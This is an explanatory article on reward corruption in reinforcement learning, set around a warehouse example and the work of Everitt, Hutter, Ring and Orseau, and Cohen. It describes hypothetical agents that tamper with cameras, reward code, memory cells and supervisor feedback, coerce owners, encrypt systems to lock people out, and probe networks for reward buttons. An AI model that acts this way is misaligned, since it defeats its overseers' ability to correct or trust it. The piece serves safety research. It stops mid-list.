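# Reward corruption: how reward-maximising agents seize their reward signal or gather computing power to raise it

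## What a reward signal is and what it means to corrupt it

Reward corruption is a failure of artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents with reward. The reward is a number the agent receives as it works, and its designers set up the scoring so that good work brings high numbers. The agent corrupts its reward when it gets high numbers some other way, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule or by taking over the equipment that produces the score. Reinforcement learning produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and developers now also use it to train large language models.

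### How reinforcement learning works

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse by directing a few robots from a computer in the back office. A supervisor watches the shelves and presses a button each time a parcel arrives on the right shelf. The button sends the agent a reward of 1. At all other times the reward is 0.

At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, which here is where the robots and parcels are. It then picks an action, such as sending a robot to the loading bay. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward signal. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. A policy can be a simple lookup table or a large neural network. Learning changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Nobody has to show the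 agent the correct action, which is very convenient because a supervisor can often recognise a good delivery without knowing the best route to it.

The agent's objective is its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward after the next action, R₂ the reward after the one following, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

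Suppose the agent compares two plans over three steps. It can deliver a nearby parcel at once and then spend two steps bringing the robot back, for rewards of 1, 0, 0. Or it can send the robot for a trolley first and deliver a parcel at each of the next two steps, for rewards of 0, 1, 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the quick delivery is worth 1 and the trolley plan is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the agent should fetch the trolley. With a discount factor of 0.5, the trolley plan is worth only 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the agent should deliver at once. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts. This is the extreme case of a myopic agent, which gives no weight to reward beyond a short, fixed period. The total is much larger for far-sighted agents. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

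Outcomes are usually uncertain, so the agent weights each possible total by its probability. If the trolley is missing half the time, and the agent delivers nothing when it is, the trolley plan has an expected value of 0.855 at a discount factor of 0.9, and the quick delivery becomes the better choice.

A reward maximiser is an agent that chooses its actions to make this expected total as large as possible. Such an agent is an idealisation. Real training algorithms only push a policy towards behaviour that earned reward in the past, and researchers disagree about whether this produces an agent that pursues reward itself.

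### The number and what it stands for

The supervisor does not care about button presses. The company wants parcels on the right shelves, and the presses are a way of telling the agent so. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the two things separate names. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the task the designers have in mind. The observed reward, or reward signal, is the number that actually reaches the agent. Three steps of an ordinary morning might go like this:

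| Step | What happens | Reward signal | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right parcel reaches the right shelf and the supervisor presses | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A wrong parcel with a misprinted label reaches the shelf and the supervisor presses | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The right parcel reaches the right shelf while the supervisor is at lunch | 0 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the signal adds up to 1.9 and the intended reward to 1.81, even though nobody has cheated. The training algorithm receives only the signal, so it will reinforce whatever led to the mislabelled delivery and give no credit for the one at lunchtime. The objective also omits the intended reward, because every R in the formula for G is a reward signal. The designers hope that the two will rise and fall together, but the agent's objective doesn't require it.

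Writing the intended reward directly into the formula would solve the problem if anyone could do it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain why this is hard in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most real tasks involve getting the outside world into some state, and an agent can check that state only through imperfect perception. Their example is a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, which can earn a high reward by closing its eyes.

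The standard theory of reinforcement learning places the calculation of reward outside the agent, beyond its power to change at will. This fairly describes a board game inside a simulator. In the warehouse, however, the button sits on a desk, and a cable connects it to a computer where a program stores the 1 or the 0. Amodei and colleagues write that the reward "must be computed somewhere, such as a sensor or a set of transistors". An agent with a wide enough range of actions could reach that place and assign itself a high reward. The whole chain that produces the signal, including the people who supply the feedback, is called the reward process, and it is part of the same physical world as the parcels.

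This gives the warehouse agent two ways to get more reward without improving its deliveries. It can take control of the button, either by holding it down with a robot arm or by sending its own signal along the cable. It can also gather computing power. More processors don't directly produce reward, but they let the agent search through more plans for getting the button pressed and better protect a button it already controls. Computing power would then be an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The agent can also combine the two, since it might need the extra computing power to reach the button.

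### Gaming and tampering

An agent can get unintended reward without touching the equipment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The reward function is the rule or program that turns information about the world into the reward signal. In the warehouse, it is the supervisor's practice of pressing the button whenever a parcel lands on the right shelf. An agent that removes a parcel at night and delivers it again in the morning is gaming that practice, which still works as before, while an agent that bypasses the button is tampering.

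Researchers have observed reward gaming in an agent trained to play Atari games. They first trained a reward model, a program that learns to predict how much reward a piece of play deserves. They then froze the model and trained a new agent from scratch to maximise the reward the model predicted. As training went on, the predicted reward climbed while the actual game score plummeted. The agent had found kinds of play that the model overrated, without altering the model.

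Leike and colleagues give an example of tampering from Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game. An agent could in theory use the bug to give itself a higher score. In 2018 they called the existing examples of this kind somewhat contrived and thought careful software design might be enough to prevent them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Designers can counter gaming by making the reward function more accurate. For example, the supervisor could keep a list of parcels already delivered. But greater accuracy doesn't help if the agent bypasses the supervisor altogether. To prevent that, designers have to protect the hardware, the software and the feedback.

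The boundary between gaming and tampering is less firm than the definitions suggest, because the same act can be either one, depending on the reward function the designers wrote down beforehand. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that fakes the sensor readings for a diamond in a vault. If the written function rewards the appearance of a diamond, the system has gamed it by producing that appearance. If it rewards an actual diamond, the system has tampered, because it has corrupted the information used to calculate the reward.

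Human feedback raises the same problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which language models manipulated users into giving favourable ratings. Everitt and colleagues had earlier called this kind of behaviour feedback tampering. The 2024 study calls it "feedback gaming" instead, arguing that the models exploited a weakness in how users give ratings without changing the users' own standards. It reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing what people prefer, but acknowledges that either term fits the mathematics.

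Everitt and colleagues offer a test that helps with the clearer cases. Designers who expect the reward function to match their intentions are assuming certain conditions, such as that the agent will not edit its code or meddle with the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the reward function when it makes one of those conditions fail. People can still disagree about which conditions the designers assumed, though hardly anyone would in the warehouse case, where the setup depends on the supervisor pressing the button.

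Other researchers use these terms more loosely. "Reward hacking" commonly covers both gaming and tampering, and some authors use "reward corruption" just as broadly. Amodei and colleagues treat physical interference with the reward as a kind of reward hacking that is particularly difficult to avoid.

### Where the word "wireheading" came from

Wireheading, the older name for reward tampering, goes back to a 1953 experiment by the psychologist James Olds, whose own account Thompson (1999) reprints in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. Olds, newly arrived at McGill University, was trying to put an electrode into a sleep-control area of a rat's midbrain, but it ended up in a different nerve pathway. The rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild current. Soon Olds could steer it to almost any spot by giving it a pulse for each step in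 the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with mash at the end of both arms and the current halfway down the right one. The rat stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrical stimulation of the brain could reinforce a rat's behaviour. In the usual experiment, a rat pressed a pedal that sent a short current into its brain. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded up to 7,000 presses an hour, depending on where the electrode was. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. To reach a pedal, well-fed rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they endured far more pain than hungry rats would for food.

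Some retellings exaggerate the story. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, though Olds's 26-hour rat did sleep. AISafety.info, an introductory website, says that some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* supports the starvation claim, citing a series of older studies in which rats chose self-stimulation over food even when this led to starvation. It also reports that rats stimulated continuously for up to six weeks lost weight at first and then regained it, and presents this as refuting the old belief that such stimulation ruins an animal's health. This result does not really contradict the older finding, because the continuously stimulated rats received the current whatever they did and never had to choose between pressing a lever and eating.

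It is also uncertain whether the rats felt much pleasure. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the electrodes may have made them want the stimulation a great deal without liking it much. This doesn't affect the theory of artificial agents, in which a reward signal is a number that shapes choices, whether or not the agent feels anything.

The term "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first printed in *Galaxy* magazine in January 1969 as *The Organleggers*, a man is found dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. He has apparently starved while the current stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven called such a person a "wirehead", and AI theorists later borrowed the word for systems that seize their own reward. AISafety.info defines wireheading as directly stimulating an agent's reward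 mechanism instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. A few thought experiments use the word differently, for an AI that is told to make people happy and does so by drugging them.

A machine that corrupts its reward signal need not become helpless like an addict. A rat that presses a pedal thousands of times an hour has little time for anything else, and it cannot control the power supply. When Olds switched off the current after half an hour in his first lever experiment, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The warehouse agent can hold its reward at the maximum by resting one robot arm on the button. Its planning software is still as capable as before, and the agent can apply it to anything that affects future reward, including the chance that someone will move the arm. According to AISafety.info, a wireheaded AI might simply stop doing anything, or a powerful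 one might act to make sure that nobody ends its wireheading.

Even the rats were less stupefied than their reputation suggests. Olds had hungry rats run a maze to reach a pedal that delivered current to their brains, and they learned the route almost as fast as rats that ran for food. Over four days, their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds to 12.

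## Where the reward process can be tampered with

Suppose the warehouse company replaces the person who watches the shelves with a camera over each shelf and a program that examines the pictures. The program judges whether the right parcel has arrived and writes a 1 or a 0 into a memory cell, which the agent reads as its reward. Once a week the supervisor checks a sample of deliveries and marks the ones the program scored wrongly, and the program adjusts itself to fit the marks. The agent can interfere with what the camera sees, the pictures sent to the program, the program itself, the memory cell or the supervisor's marks, with different results.

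### From the shelf to the memory cell

At the camera, the agent could have a robot tape a photograph of a correctly filled shelf in front of the lens. The program still works as designed, but it receives a picture of a delivery and writes a 1. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering (RF stands for reward function). In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) adds the example of a surveillance agent that earns more reward when there is less crime and short-circuits its cameras so that they record none. The extreme case is the "delusion box", a thought experiment in which a highly capable agent builds an enclosure around itself and its reward function and controls everything that reaches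 them.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of the relationship that the designers expect between the facts that matter for the task and the observations that reach the reward function. The designers allow this relationship to vary somewhat, since a robot has to be able to turn its head and this harmlessly changes what its camera records. The agent tampers when it pushes the relationship outside the permitted range. The definition refers to facts that matter for the task so that it covers cases like a photograph taped in front of the camera. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, but its pictures no longer depend on where the parcels are.

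This kind of tampering can also deprive the agent of information it uses. If the agent steers its robots by the same cameras that the reward function uses, it sees the photograph too and loses track of the real shelf. If the reward function has its own cameras, the agent can fake their pictures and still see the real shelf, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

The agent could instead rewrite the program so that it returns 1 for any picture. The cameras would still record empty shelves, and the agent could see that they were empty, but its reward would be 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. Having the program deduct a large penalty for any attempt to edit it would not solve this, because replacing the program would also remove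 the penalty.

The agent could also change the program less directly, by leaving its code alone and forging supervisor's marks that approve of empty shelves. The program would then learn as designed, but from false evidence, and the agent's rewards would rise once it had learned from the forged marks. In a scenario from Everitt and Hutter, a city lets an AI system manage its water, electricity, traffic and public funding according to preferences that residents submit through a website. While testing improvements to the website, the system learns that it can submit preferences too. It soon submits approval of everything it does, including its own approvals, and the residents' views have less and less influence.

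An agent can also influence its reward without forgery, by choosing what to ask or whom to ask. Everitt and Hutter also describe a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils and asks its supervisor a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) uses a small simulated world in which an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. One reward function gives 10 for reaching the banker's money, and the other gives 1 for reaching the doctor's stethoscope. If the agent can choose which parent to ask, and so influence which function it learns, it has a reason to seek the answer that leads to the higher reward.

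When a person gives out the reward directly, the agent can sometimes manipulate or coerce that person. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a household robot receives its reward from a remote control that responds only to its owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one each time it gets less than the maximum reward. The fingerprint reader and the encryption both work perfectly but do nothing to prevent this.

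The remaining target is the memory cell that stores the reward. Everitt and Hutter describe an automated system administrator that is inspecting a suspicious process when it notices that a variable in the computer's memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It can push its reward far above the normal range by changing that variable. It then starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the number again. In a cruder example, a robot presses a reward button on its head by banging it against a wall.

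The parcels, the pictures and the supervisor's marks no longer affect the agent's reward once the agent controls the cell. However, the program writes a new value to the cell at every step, so overwriting it once raises the reward for only one step, whereas a change to the reward function can keep raising it. An agent that attacks the cell has to keep overwriting it or, like the system administrator, lock everyone else out.

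### Causal influence diagrams

According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), researchers had previously discussed most of these attacks separately, often with philosophical arguments or a mathematical model built for one problem. Causal influence diagrams let researchers study the attacks together. These diagrams represent a decision problem using squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise (here, the rewards), and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

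In the warehouse, a simplified diagram would contain these two chains of arrows:

action → parcels on the shelves → reward

action → reward function → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the parcels. The agent can also affect its reward through the reward function, because that program runs on a computer the agent can reach.

Everitt and colleagues set two conditions for an event to be an instrumental goal: the agent must be able to cause it, and it must increase the agent's reward. A part of the diagram can meet both conditions only if it lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. Rain fails the first condition because the agent cannot change the weather, even though rain may delay the lorries and so lower the reward. Scratches on the floor fail the second because the robots can make them but they don't affect the reward. The reward function, the camera,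 the memory cell and the supervisor's marks all lie on such a chain; the marks affect the reward by training the program. A camera that the agent shares with the reward function lies on two chains. One runs straight to the reward and gives the agent a reason to fake the pictures. The other runs through the agent's later decisions, which go better when the pictures are accurate.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the idea exact for a single decision. Take some part X of the diagram, such as the reward function, and imagine that the agent could choose an action d purely for its effect on X, while everything else went on as before. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if this would change its expected total reward U:

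E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent knows when it decides, and the inequality must hold for every optimal policy. The paper proves that a diagram "admits" such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

The word "admits" means only that the incentive exists for at least one set of effect strengths, because an arrow shows only that one thing *can* depend on another. A diagram that contains the chain therefore doesn't prove that an instrumental goal is present. Suppose the warehouse program already returned the maximum reward for every picture. The agent could still edit the program, and its reward would still come from the program, so the chain would be intact. But no edit could raise the reward, so the agent would have no reason to make one. If the chain is missing, the diagram does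 rule out an instrumental goal, because the agent cannot gain by influencing X, however strong the other effects are.

Even a negative result depends on an accurate diagram. If the designers forget that a robot can reach the network cable, they will leave out an arrow and may wrongly conclude that the memory cell is safe. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method requires knowing the causal relationships in advance, cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and works poorly when the relationships change over time.

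An agent can also have an incentive to tamper without intending to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes what an optimal policy would gain by controlling something from what an agent intends, which depends on its reasons for choosing its policy. If an agent's actions can change its reward by changing the reward function, designers have good reason to look for tampering, but they would need other evidence to show that a particular system is trying to tamper, or even that it can.

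### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board holds one diamond and two rocks, which the agent pushes by walking into them. The user wants the diamond in a goal area and the rocks kept out of it. At each step the agent receives this reward:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

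The two parameters θ (theta), each either +1 or −1, determine the reward function. Each parameter has its own square on the board, and its sign flips when the agent steps on that square. When the agent visits the user's square, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start these values are reversed, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The designers assume that the agent will pass the user on its way to the objects and stay off the squares that flip the parameters.

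The paper gives the formula and the board, from which the rewards for three end states follow by arithmetic:

| What the agent does | θ_diamond | θ_rock | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| Avoids the user and collects only the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and collects only the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

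The outcome the user wants has the lowest observed reward of the three. An optimal standard agent, which maximises observed reward, sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. The rock parameter starts at +1, so the agent only has to step on the diamond switch once. A visit to the user wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could step on the rock switch after the correction and have both parameters at +1 again.

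Suppose the detour makes the agent start collecting its full reward ten steps later than it would have with the rocks alone. The agent gives up 10 × 2 = 20 in reward and then gains an extra 1 at every step, so without discounting it makes up the loss after 20 more steps. Tampering could reduce the agent's total reward in a very short episode, but in a long one the delay hardly matters.

An agent can tamper with its reward function by preventing a change as well as by making one. The agent that collects only the rocks never touches a switch and leaves its reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the agent walks around the person who would have corrected the function.

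Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents on a related gridworld modelled on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The reward function was correct at the start, but the board had more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could earn more by pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned that tampering brought more reward. It finished with a higher observed reward than a redesigned agent that didn't tamper, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The experiment confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm will tamper with its reward when the way to do so is easy to find. It is much weaker evidence about systems that would have to discover a hidden flaw in real software, since the researchers had put the reward word where the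 agent could push it.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a sensor-tampering version, in which the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. Visiting a special square lets it add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving the real diamond. It has to stop at four because trying to add a fifth clears the lens.

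### What counts as tampering, and what counts as wireheading

The two switches are part of a reward function only because the designers decided to treat them that way. Someone else could describe the same board as a game with one fixed scoring rule, in which certain squares change the value of rocks and diamonds. An agent that stepped on the switches would then be playing well rather than tampering. Everitt and colleagues accept this. They think nobody can identify reward function tampering from a standard description of the states, actions and rewards alone, because it doesn't specify which part of the world the designers treat as the reward function.

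Sensor tampering, like the faked diamond in the vault, borders on gaming. Everitt and colleagues describe it as a special kind of gaming, in which the reward function gives the wrong reward because its input is false. Other gaming involves no false input. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, an agent learned to circle through the same few targets without finishing the race, collecting points that were real under the game's rules. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) sets this distinction aside. It treats both the circling boat and a house robot that finds a corrupt reward in the shower as cases of corrupt reward, because both observe high reward while their true reward is zero. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the field differently, into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy".

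Authors disagree even more about what "wireheading" means. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word only for direct interference with the reward signal and gives separate names to tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. Everitt and Hutter call direct changes to the stored reward the "quintessential" case, but also count changes to the reward function. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applies the word to input tampering as well. The agent in that study earns reward by relieving artificial needs and can press a button that resets them, which changes the reward function's inputs but not the function itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process, and their main example is a language model whose reward is the grade it gives itself.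 *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists wireheading and reward tampering as separate categories.

These differences matter when someone claims to have prevented wireheading. Encrypting the memory cell may prevent wireheading in the forum post's sense, but the warehouse company's agent can still tape a photograph over the camera. A commenter on the post would group all the forms of tampering together, arguing that a single change to how agents evaluate their plans would remove them all. Another commenter doubts this, because the values an agent uses to judge its plans might favour tampering.

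## Why a reward maximiser prefers the button to the task

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent stepped on the diamond switch because doing so gave it a reward of 3 a step rather than 2. Any reward maximiser chooses between the task and the button by the same comparison. If the agent already knows it can take the button, working out when the button gives more reward is mostly arithmetic. An agent that doesn't know this has to learn from experience what its reward depends on. There is an argument that it would then choose the button too, but this depends on several assumptions that people can reasonably dispute.

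### AIXI, an agent with unlimited intelligence

Theorists often start with an agent of unlimited intelligence, because nobody can then put its behaviour down to stupidity. Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known one, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. At each step it goes through every possible program and discards those that fail to reproduce its history so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then works out how much reward each plan would bring under each program, and follows the plan with the highest weighted total:

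value of a plan = Σ 2^(−L) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

The sum runs over all the remaining programs. Here r₁ is the next reward and rₘ is the last one within the agent's horizon, the number of steps it plans ahead. A plan can include different responses depending on what the agent sees.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as more a theory than an algorithm, because a computer could get ever closer to AIXI's choices, but there would be no way to tell when it had reached them. AIXI is still the usual model of an ideal reinforcement learner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats "universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence.

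Like any reward maximiser, AIXI chooses its actions only to raise its reward signal. If it ran the warehouse, it would deliver parcels only because, under most of the programs that fit its history, delivering them makes the next reward a 1.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter warned that intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. He also considered an agent with no people to manipulate, whose reward serves its survival, and wrote that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought it would probably resist, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. But AIXI maximises the reward signal, and survival is useful to it only as a means of collecting more reward. An agent that has fixed its signal at the maximum can still look after itself, and has good reason to. Fifteen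 years later, Hutter co-wrote a paper that reached the opposite conclusion to his 2007 one.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, introduced the delusion box in a simpler form than the enclosure around the agent described earlier. It is a filter between the environment and the agent's inputs. The agent writes the filter's program and can change it at every step. At first the filter lets everything through unaltered. Ring and Orseau meant it to represent the shortcuts that an intelligent agent is likely to find in the real world, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

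Each observation in their model consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and some other information. A reinforcement-learning agent can have the box replace the reward with a constant 1 and leave the rest alone, so it still sees the world as it is. Without the box, its average reward r̄ is below 1. The agent isn't sure that the box exists and gives this a probability P. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds on the average reward per step:

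- Using the box is worth at least P, because it brings 1 if the box exists and cannot bring less than 0 if it doesn't.
- Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because in a world without a box the agent might, at the very best, earn 1 by honest work.

The first is larger than the second when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

So an agent that earns 0.7 by working will use the box by the time it is 77% sure the box exists, and an agent that earns 0.2 needs to be only 56% sure. These figures are somewhat high because the comparison favours honest work. If work earns 0.7 whether or not the box exists, the first agent needs to be only 70% sure.

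Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion about two kinds of agent that receive no reward from outside. A goal-seeking agent scores when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the score halves with each step it takes to get there. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world, but three faked observations in a row would look like success. By their formula, it will use the box if the chance of this working is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent scores each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to feed itself predictable observations. Unlike the reinforcement learner, both agents have to replace what they see, which blinds them to the world.

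The fourth kind, a knowledge-seeking agent, scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that it will not consistently use the box. The agent wrote the box's program itself, so it can learn little from the output, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box while the box is running.

They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He still takes the problem seriously, and points out that the reasoning would also apply to an agent that didn't get its probabilities from AIXI's way of weighting programs. He proposes changing what the agent maximises, so that it scores its learned model of the world instead of its inputs.

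In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard writes that the knowledge-seeking agent may prefer real observations if the box cannot produce random ones and the agent cannot predict the environment. Random observations are a problem because they are always surprising, and an agent can mistake surprise for knowledge.

### What happened in AIXIjs

The thesis *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes software of the same name that runs scaled-down versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. Aslanides used it to test three knowledge-seeking agents on a grid with a source of random noise next to their starting point. Two of the agents seek improbable observations, as Ring and Orseau's agent does, and they stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly. The third values an observation only if it changes the agent's beliefs about the environment, and it ignored the noise and explored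 as normal. A delusion box containing a random number generator could therefore capture even a knowledge-seeking agent, depending on how its designers define knowledge.

Aslanides also built a demonstration of wireheading. An AIXI-like agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The maze also contains a blue tile that modifies the agent's sensors, so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it looks for the dispenser until the blue tile comes within six steps, then heads straight for the blue tile. After that, every action brings the same enormous reward, and the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

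The demonstration shows that such an agent still prefers the button after the approximations needed to run it on an ordinary computer, but it doesn't show an agent discovering how to tamper. The agent headed for the blue tile before ever standing on it, so its model of the maze must already have included what the tile does. With a reward of 10¹⁶ available, practically any planner would have done the same.

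The blue tile was in the maze from the start, but the agent ignored it until it could plan far enough ahead to reach it. Planning horizons matter a great deal in reward corruption, including for agents outside grid worlds.

### When it pays to look for a button

Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has explored enough to be fairly confident about the box. This leaves open whether a reward maximiser would look for a button that it only suspects it could reach.

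Suppose the warehouse agent earns an average of 0.7 a step by delivering parcels. It could instead spend 50 steps probing the office network, earning nothing in the meantime, with a 20% chance of finding a way to get 1.0 a step from then on. If the search fails, it goes back to the parcels. With a horizon of H steps and no discounting, the two plans are worth:

work: 0.7 × H

search first: (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.7) × (H − 50) = 0.76 × (H − 50)

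The 50-step search reduces reward by 0.76 a step, or 38 in total, and yields a gain of 0.06 a step. It increases total reward once H exceeds 38/0.06, or about 633 steps.

| Horizon in steps | Work | Search first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 38 |
| 633 | 443 | 443 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 722 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,562 |

A 20% chance is far below the 77% in Ring and Orseau's formula. The figures differ because their agent commits itself to the box, whereas this agent can return to work after a failed attempt, losing only 50 steps.

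Changing the numbers moves the threshold but rarely removes it, because searching is better over a long enough horizon whenever the task gives less than the maximum reward and the search has some chance of success. If the chance of success is 2% instead of 20%, the threshold is about 5,900 steps. If the task gives a reward of 0.95 per step instead of 0.7, it is 4,800 steps. Discounting future reward acts like a shorter horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, working is worth 70 and searching 46. With a factor of 0.999, working is worth 700 and searching 723. Searching becomes better at a factor of about 0.9984.

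All this assumes that a failed search has no further consequences. In a real warehouse, the supervisor might notice the probing and switch the agent off. If that happens after more than about 11% of failed searches, the agent can expect to lose more than it gains by searching, however long its horizon. So even with unlimited time, whether a reward maximiser looks for the button depends on how risky the search is.

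### An agent that must learn what its reward depends on

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that, unlike the one discussed so far, starts without knowing what a button is or what taking it would bring, and has to infer its goal from its observations. They argue that such an agent, if sufficiently advanced, will still intervene in its own reward, even if every reward it has received was deserved.

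"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. This is the hardest case for the paper's argument, because it rules out a flawed reward function. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. They hope the agent will learn how its actions change the number and then make the world better.

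After a while, at least two explanations fit the agent's long record of rewards. In the first, the reward equals the number on the box, and so follows the state of the world. In the second, the reward equals the number that the camera sees. Cohen calls the first the distal model, because its source of reward is far from the agent, and the second the proximal model, because its source is close. As long as nothing has come between the camera and the box, both models have predicted every past reward exactly, and more data of the same kind will not show which is right.

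The agent can separate them with a sheet of paper. It writes a different number on the paper and holds it in front of the lens. With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Paper over the lens | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

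The distal model has now made a false prediction, so the agent discards it. From then on, the best plan is the one that puts the highest number in front of the camera, and the state of the world matters only where it affects that number.

The experiment had only one possible result, because every reward reaches the agent through the signal and the designers cannot reward it any other way. Cohen and colleagues argue that when people send a large reward to show that something has pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

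The agent could also consider the hypothesis that its reward is the number sent along the wire after the program has read the camera's picture. A test in which that number differed from the one the camera saw would support this hypothesis.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. This agent has reason to try gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. In the warehouse, accidents would give the agent some evidence without any experiment, since the mislabelled parcel and the lunchtime delivery already contradict "reward follows the parcels". The agent might then settle on "reward follows what the supervisor believes", which is closer to the truth but means that fooling the supervisor earns as much reward as working.

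### The six assumptions

Cohen went through the assumptions behind the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. There are six:

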